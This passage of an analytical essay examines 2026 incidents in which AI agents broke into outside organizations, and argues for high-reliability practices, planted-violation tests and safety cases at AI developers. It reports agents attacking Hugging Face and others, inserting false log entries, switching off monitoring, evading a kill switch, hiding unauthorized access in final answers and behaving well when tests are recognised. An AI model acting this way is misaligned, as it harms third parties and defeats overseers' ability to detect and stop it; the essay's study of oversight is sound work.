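The hospital-bed case is the only one here with exact dates for the event, its discovery and its publication. OpenAI took 57 days to find it and another 63 to publish it. Only the first delay was a failure of detection, but the case was absent from the public record during both.

Several cases became public because someone outside the company acted. Google confirmed its break-ins after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare case and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The Australian government said no personal information had been accessed.

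Independent researchers exposed the wiki case. According to Fortune (2026), agents made more than 15,000 edits to the site, which few people still used. A volunteer moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network started browsing the site as a person would, and the edits stopped the next day. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki a month before the Hugging Face attack came to light. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

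The cases are also less independent than they appear, because several involved the same contractor. The security firm Irregular ran the tests in which Google's model broke into other companies, and it had also run the tests in earlier cases. When Meta disclosed a break-in on 5 August, Irregular said it involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had made public a week before. A fault at one contractor could therefore cause incidents at several developers, and one developer's search for incidents could alert the others.

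New cases were still appearing in late October. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes the most recent, in which an Anthropic agent got past a paywall to obtain total vote counts from Georgia's voter data.

### What the quiet weeks were worth

Until 21 July, OpenAI's public record included no attack by its agents on another company. The same was true of Anthropic and Google for weeks or months after their models had broken into other organizations. These incidents looked like non-events because nobody had found them or made them public, whereas on the aircraft carriers nothing went wrong because people kept correcting errors.

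A quiet period is more reassuring the more likely we were to notice trouble. Suppose a developer's agents misbehave seriously every week, and its monitoring has a 10% chance of revealing this each week. The chance of ten quiet weeks, roughly the length of OpenAI's delay, is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the monitoring has a 50% chance each week, the chance of ten quiet weeks falls to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Ten quiet weeks are therefore less than 3 times as likely if nothing is wrong as if the agents are misbehaving with the weaker monitoring, but about 1,000 times as likely with the stronger.

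This assumes that each week brings a new chance of detection, which may be badly wrong. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack. A monitor that doesn't cover an activity will miss it every week, so ten weeks without an alert are no better evidence that nothing happened than one week is.

Checking a sample of records doesn't help much either when incidents are rare. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. If each was in a separate run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 98% chance of missing all three. A 95% chance of finding at least one would have required a sample of about 89,000.

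An agent's account of its work may not reveal an unauthorized action. In the hospital-bed case, the model's final answer left out how it had obtained the data. Another AI model graded the work and, according to Financiarul, marked some answers correct without consistently flagging the unauthorized access. A tally of successful tasks would have included some of these answers. Unlike Transocean's injury rate, this tally would have measured the same task in which the violation occurred.

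Slow detection also distorts trends. By mid-October OpenAI's reporting page listed 19 incidents, most from May or June. This might mean that its new safeguards worked, or that it had yet to find many incidents from later months. Suppose a company has ten incidents every month and finds 20% of them by the end of the same month, 50% by the end of the next month and 90% by the end of the month after that. At the end of September it would have found nine incidents from July, five from August and two from September. A chart would show a fall of nearly 80% in two months, although the actual number of incidents per month had stayed the same.

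For the same reason, we shouldn't read too much into how quickly OpenAI disclosed the October incidents. It reported them within 17 days, while the June incidents took months. But any incident from 3 October that became public by 20 October must have had a delay of 17 days or less. Other incidents from the same week might not have been discovered yet. To show that it had become faster, OpenAI would have to publish the dates of occurrence and discovery for every incident over a longer period.

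A rise in disclosures is just as hard to interpret, because, as with near misses, it may only mean that more people are willing to report. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems in September.

### Would the signs have looked clear at the time?

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once we know it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls the earlier events "warning signs" in its headline. The on-call staff on 27 June didn't know what, if anything, the alert warned of. They were overseeing a test in which agents were supposed to attack software, so suspicious network activity would not have seemed strange.

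OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its post from the same day says they *should* have. The first claim is almost certainly true. Supporting the second requires showing that a sensible person would have acted on what was known in May or June.

Not everyone who studies this behaviour professionally expected the attack. One of the three outside investigators titled a personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

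To judge the June decision fairly, we need to know how many similar signs led to nothing. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, listed 44 cases by June 2026, but the true number was much larger. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, most of which were not known to have caused real-world harm. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and some were failed attempts. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many episodes.

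Suppose 20 of 20,000 episodes, or one in 1,000, led to serious harm outside the company. Suppose also that an alert like the one in June is ten times as likely in a run heading for serious harm as in one that isn't. The chance that such an alert precedes serious harm would then be about 1%, so a responder who expected no serious harm would be right about 99 times out of 100.

Even then, it wouldn't be right to let the run continue. At a 1% risk, pausing is worthwhile if the harm it prevents would be more than about 100 times as great as the harm done by pausing. Stopping one evaluation for a day does little harm, whereas OpenAI says its response to the attack came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". The on-call staff may have judged the probability sensibly but given too little weight to the possible harm. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most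 severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At NASA the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, the people who wanted to delay had to prove that launching was unsafe.

Staff could also have looked for one hazard without waiting for an alert, namely tasks that agents might be unable to complete. The first message on the board came from an agent whose task required a file it could not get. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and 198 of its 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight here too, since it found this connection afterwards. But anyone could have counted the unsolved tasks beforehand,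 and the team that saw the board in May could have asked what the agents using it were trying to do.

Hindsight also affects the claim that better monitoring would have caught the attack. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors using lessons from the incident, so the incident is not quite a fair test of them. A better test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had not studied, and would also measure how often the monitors raise false alarms.

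The count of harmless episodes may be too high. Mills's sources said that most were *not known* to have caused harm, but finding harm depends on the same detection that missed the attack for days and other break-ins for months. The hospital-bed run would not have counted as an incident at all until 13 August. If some supposedly harmless episodes did harm that nobody has found, the risk behind an alert like the one in June is higher than it appears from the records.

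A developer could reduce both problems by asking people from another company to review a random sample of old alerts without telling them how each one turned out. The reviewers would mark the runs they would have paused, and investigators would then closely examine every run in the sample, including those that had seemed harmless. The June alert is now too famous to use, but tens of thousands of other episodes are available.

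## The proposal to run AI developers as high-reliability organizations

After the break-ins of 2026, several writers proposed that AI developers copy industries with decades of experience in handling dangerous technology. One of them, David Robinson, spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company deals with dangerous capabilities. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He resigned and gave his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. In a passage that People Matters quotes, he wrote that leading AI companies "need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. The Berkeley group had chosen a nuclear plant and air traffic control for its first studies,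 so Robinson was in effect asking AI developers to become high-reliability organizations.

Before the incidents, *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, had offered developers lessons from HROs, such as tracking failures and letting the person who knows most about a problem decide how to solve it. Another post, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, expressed more doubt about how well these lessons apply to AI research. It also noted that the book they came from recommended changes to an organization's culture without reporting any case where those changes had been tried and had worked.

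### Borrowing from nuclear power

OpenAI relies on what it calls *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. Robinson thinks this has become too dangerous. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wants AI companies to rely more on the safety expertise of other fields. He also thinks they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, before they build significantly more capable systems.

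The first change can have only a limited effect without the second. Nuclear power and aviation learned their methods through disasters that killed thousands of people, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* notes. AI companies can borrow the general lessons, such as how to back up a safeguard or investigate an accident. But they also have to find out how a model behaves when nothing indicates that it is being observed, a problem nuclear engineers never had with reactors.

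OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It also said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That same week it had shelved a launch because the model failed its safety tests. Robinson had complained about the pace of work and the confidence behind it. Most of OpenAI's reply concerns extra safeguards, and only the pauses address that complaint.

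Two other writers took nuclear power as a model for getting companies to supervise one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear companies realized that one bad operator could destroy public confidence in all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experts from each company to inspect the others' plants. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, recommended it as a model in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He thinks INPO succeeded because it concentrated on learning about risks rather than imposing binding rules and penalties. The industry also supplied its own best experts, and Victor warns that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than no review.

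Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* also compares AI firms with the nuclear industry and calls the firms hostages of one another. Victor used the same image when he told KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that the nuclear industry was only as viable as its worst performer. This shared risk gives companies a reason to inspect their rivals. Bhardwaj adds that if one AI firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, which gives them a reason to cut corners. Peer review would help more with the shared risk than with the pressure to cut corners.

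Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, doubt that an industry can police itself. From Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they draw four mechanisms by which organizations drift toward disaster:

- pressure to produce
- treating past success as proof of safety
- divisions within the organization that keep information from the people who decide
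- outside oversight that loses its independence

They argue that AI developers show all four at once, so a developer could complete every safety procedure and still drift. They want safety staff to have the authority to delay a release and to report outside the chain of command that is under pressure to launch. Before each launch, staff would also imagine that it had gone badly wrong and work out which decisions had led to the failure.

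Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered, including aviation. This makes it more plausible that AI developers have them too, but it weakens the forecast of disaster. If airlines with excellent safety records also show the dynamics, we can't use their presence at a company to judge how close it is to an accident.

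*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), named for a common measure of model performance, adds that improving the model is not enough, because safety depends on the whole system, including the people who run it and what their employer rewards. The paper also criticizes "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", meaning audits and paperwork done without considering how they would make anything safer. A company that adopted the five HRO principles as a checklist could create another such ritual.

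### The five principles at AI developers

Developers have begun to search for their failures. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its past evaluation runs, and OpenAI wants to report incidents to the US government, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. But these efforts deal with incidents that have already happened, whereas *preoccupation with failure* means looking for small errors before they do harm. Robinson described nearly the opposite attitude at OpenAI, writing that its approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

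*Reluctance to simplify* is harder to achieve in an industry that compares products by test scores. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a program that selected high-risk patients for extra care, using the past cost of their care to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spent far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias but chose a measure that hid it. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organizations reward curmudgeons, people who keep asking what a good score leaves out.

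On an aircraft carrier, a dozen people can follow a landing on one radio net, but nobody could have followed 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages. *Sensitivity to operations* at an AI developer therefore depends largely on automated monitors. OpenAI says it is improving its real-time monitoring to intercept problems earlier in training. However, a monitor is a poor substitute for an independent listener if the agents can tamper with it. In October, OpenAI's agents switched off or weakened the monitoring in two coding jobs.

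Under a new OpenAI rule, responders should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes, which is an example of *commitment to resilience*. But the pause has to work when someone orders it. Robinson cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, so developers should rehearse stopping a run as they would a fire drill. Some decisions also leave no chance to recover. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it cannot recall the copies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps that regulation needs to fill.

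A comment under *High reliability orgs and AI companies* objects to the fifth principle, deference to expertise, because people in aviation usually describe such deference as a cause of failure. A copilot who trusts the captain's expertise may not point out a mistake. But in an HRO, the copilot may be the person who knows most about the problem at hand.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has a safety panel led by Zico Kolter, and that the panel's oversight was a key part of the agreements that let the company restructure. Such a panel can review a launch, but it can't watch a test overnight. A developer needs on-call staff for that, and they must be able to stop a run without first proving it is dangerous, as the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing. Barkett and colleagues would also require managers to answer safety objections in writing.

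Organizations can also lose expertise when people leave. Mint reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, has left and that the company dismissed three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Aircraft carriers cope with constant turnover by having almost everyone train someone else.

### What a developer could measure when nothing happens

The most informative test would probably be for a small team to secretly insert simulated violations, such as an agent's request to a forbidden server, into ordinary runs and record how many are caught. If the monitors and staff caught 36 of 40, the estimated catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 97%.

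The team could then estimate how many real violations it was missing. At a 90% catch rate, finding nine would suggest that about ten had occurred. But real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones, especially if an agent disguises them. If staff caught only 30% of the real ones, finding nine would mean that about 30 had occurred and about 21 had been missed. The team could make its test harder by copying methods from past incidents, such as the false log entries that agents inserted during the July attack.

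A catch rate measures only monitored runs, and OpenAI's automated monitors did not cover the evaluations that led to the attack. A company that monitors 90% of its runs and catches 90% of the violations in them will catch 81% of all violations if they are equally common in monitored and unmonitored runs. If half of the violations occur in the unmonitored 10% of runs, it will catch only 45%. This could easily happen, because developers switch off safeguards for the tests that measure dangerous abilities. They should therefore report what share of those tests they monitor instead of giving one figure for all runs.

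Speed matters too. OpenAI took almost eight weeks after the first sighting of the message board to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Planted violations measure speed more fairly than real incidents, because the team knows when each one began, even if nobody has noticed it yet. A company could improve its time by escalating everything, so it would also need to count false alarms.

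Launch delays prompted by safety evidence are a more ambiguous sign. Suppose a developer that takes its tests seriously delays one launch in five, while one that treats them as a formality delays one in fifty. Ten launches in a row without a delay would be nearly eight times as likely at the second developer (0.98¹⁰ against 0.8¹⁰). But a serious developer would also have no delays if all its models were safe. It would help to know whether the company wrote down before each test what result would stop the launch, and how often it launched anyway after getting that result.

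Developers probably have too few serious incidents to check whether these measures predict them. But they have tens of thousands of minor episodes, which could serve as a substitute, as kicks do in drilling. If teams that catch more planted violations also have fewer unplanned ones, after adjusting for how closely each team looks for them, that would be a reason to trust the measure.

### From "no incident" to a safety case

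A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The people who want to go ahead have to make this argument, and an absence of incidents is at most part of their evidence. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to show that flying was unsafe.

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that AI safety needs arguments of this kind because its claims are about what a model will not do, even when users or circumstances push it to. Benchmarks can show a model's capabilities, but a safety researcher learns most from failures, such as the 0.1% of tests failed by a model that passes 99.9%.

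OpenAI's statement that it is making sure its models don't become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure" is a claim of this kind. To support it for a single training run or evaluation, the company would have to list its assumptions, which might include that agents cannot reach the internet or communicate with one another, that monitors cover the run, and that staff can stop it. For each assumption, the company would need to give evidence and name an observation that would prove the assumption wrong.

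Such a list might have changed the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue. If permission to run the evaluation had depended on a written claim that the agents were isolated from one another, the message board would have disproved that claim, giving the on-call staff grounds to stop the evaluation even if they saw nothing dangerous in the board.

A written safety argument can still be a bad one. In its formal argument for flying with eroded O-rings, Thiokol set a limit on erosion that one ring exceeded the following year, and Mulloy waived the resulting launch constraint six times. A safety case therefore needs a rule for what happens when a premise fails, and the people under pressure to launch should not be able to waive that rule.

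A case that depends on several premises is also less likely to hold than any one of them. If it has five independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. Robinson's layers of redundancy are supposed to help, because harm then requires several safeguards to fail together. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in 1,000 times if their failures were independent. But if a single flaw defeats all three 2% of the time, as might happen when an agent gains control of the computer they run on, the overall failure rate is about 2.1%, or 21 times as high.

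Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose model is safe, because there is no limit to what people may ask it to do. He compares safety evidence to clinical trials, which can't cover every patient but still make claims about a drug easier to challenge. This standard is sensible, but it requires somebody to challenge the claims. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, which he coded alone, he found none that cited an outside replication, audit or adversarial test of its central claim. With so few papers, the result is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, but even that would be low for a field that often claims something is absent.

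### Studying ordinary agent runs

In one respect, Safety-II suits AI agents better than pilots or nurses, because agents' runs can leave detailed transcripts. Developers can already use incident reviews to decide what to look for in them. During the July attack, agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, so a developer could study what agents ordinarily do when they cannot get something they need.

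Here are made-up results for 2,200 runs in which an agent lacked access to a file. Half of the agents, chosen at random, saw only an error message. The other half also saw a note that said the file was off limits and explained how to report the problem.

| What the agent saw | Runs | Stopped or reported the problem | Looked for a way around, but broke no rule | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
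| Error message only | 1,100 | 1,056 | 40 | 4 |
| Error message and note | 1,100 | 1,078 | 20 | 2 |

An incident log would contain only the six runs in the last column. They suggest that the note helps, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time even if the note made no difference. If the researcher also counts the agents that looked for a way around, she has 44 cases against 22, a split at least as uneven as chance would produce only about 1% of the time. Most of this useful evidence comes from runs in which no rule was broken.

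An AI developer can copy a run at the moment a monitor intervened, let the copy continue in a simulated environment, and see whether harm would have followed. An airline cannot repeat a landing approach exactly to make the same comparison.

This depends on the agent behaving in the simulation as it would in reality. Robinson worries that the latest models may recognize a test and behave well to get a good score, then act differently in real use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. If a model breaks a serious rule in 1% of real tasks but behaves perfectly in the 95% of tests that it recognizes, it will break the rule in only 0.05% of tests. It would have a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a violation, but almost no chance if it recognized none of them. Transcripts of real work are less prone to this problem,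 although a model may also behave better when it knows that someone reads them.

After a model completes 3,000 runs without a violation, the rule of three puts a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on its violation rate, but that bound does not apply to the next model. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing cited a subsystem's success in a military tanker as evidence that it would be safe in the 737 MAX. The two versions differed in important ways, and two 737 MAX airliners crashed. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier deployments as precedent and requiring new evidence for each more capable system.

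Staff and their habits carry over from one model to the next, so a developer could track over several years how well its staff respond to planted violations, while retesting its automated monitors against each new model, which may be better at evading them.

### Racing with an unfamiliar technology

Unlike the organizations in the original HRO research, which used technology they knew well under close regulation and with little market pressure, AI developers have a new technology, weak regulation and fierce competition. Even the Navy was not always reliable, and it had decades of practice before researchers studied why its carriers were so safe.

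*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is by a physicist who spent six years at a firm that built things like guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The author thinks people who have begun writing engineering-style specifications for AGI (AI with general abilities comparable to a human's) are wasting their time. The physicist finds some truth in the demand for engineering rigour, but directs it at OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI. If nobody yet knows enough to write a good specification, better paperwork won't solve the problem, though building more slowly might.

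People also disagree about what AI developers can learn from nuclear power. The commenter who objected to deference thinks that running a nuclear plant safely is easy and that most of the industry's precautions are unnecessary. The AI Now Institute's *Power companies are using AI to build nuclear power plants* quotes an expert who takes the opposite view, that "it's safe because we make it safe". The accident record can't settle this alone, but INPO's inspections would be better evidence. If reviewers regularly find faults that could have led to a serious accident, the precautions are useful and AI developers might want to copy them.

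Peer review also depends on companies agreeing to it. Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups* reports that every American nuclear operator used to join INPO, but only one of nine new startups has. Victor thinks industries police themselves mostly because they fear disaster and stricter regulation, and that the US government seems to have lost the ability to threaten AI companies credibly. Taha reports in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* that the three companies are nevertheless working on a joint body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, accuses the leading developers of forming a "cartel". His suspicion is reasonable even if their motives are good, because rules that large companies write for themselves may be too expensive for small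 ones.

Paying outside auditors creates a different problem, because a company can look for a lenient one. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the rating it wanted could go to a more compliant agency. If four auditors would each independently reject an unsafe model 70% of the time, a company that kept asking would have a 76% chance of finding one that approved it. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that the companies instead insure one another through a mutual insurer that would set standards and review incidents. Each company would then lose money from another's accident and have less reason to want a lenient review.

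Government testers have no such conflict, but they have less power than nuclear regulators. Mint puts the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. Yet *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even the British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The parliamentary committee lists this among the gaps in the UK's approach, along with the lack of independent verification and mandatory incident reporting.

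A developer can plant violations, rehearse stopping a run and study ordinary transcripts without delaying its launches much, but one that plans as slowly as Robinson wants may fall behind competitors that don't. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has backed him. If their companies published how many planted violations their staff had missed, outsiders could judge how urgent a slowdown is.
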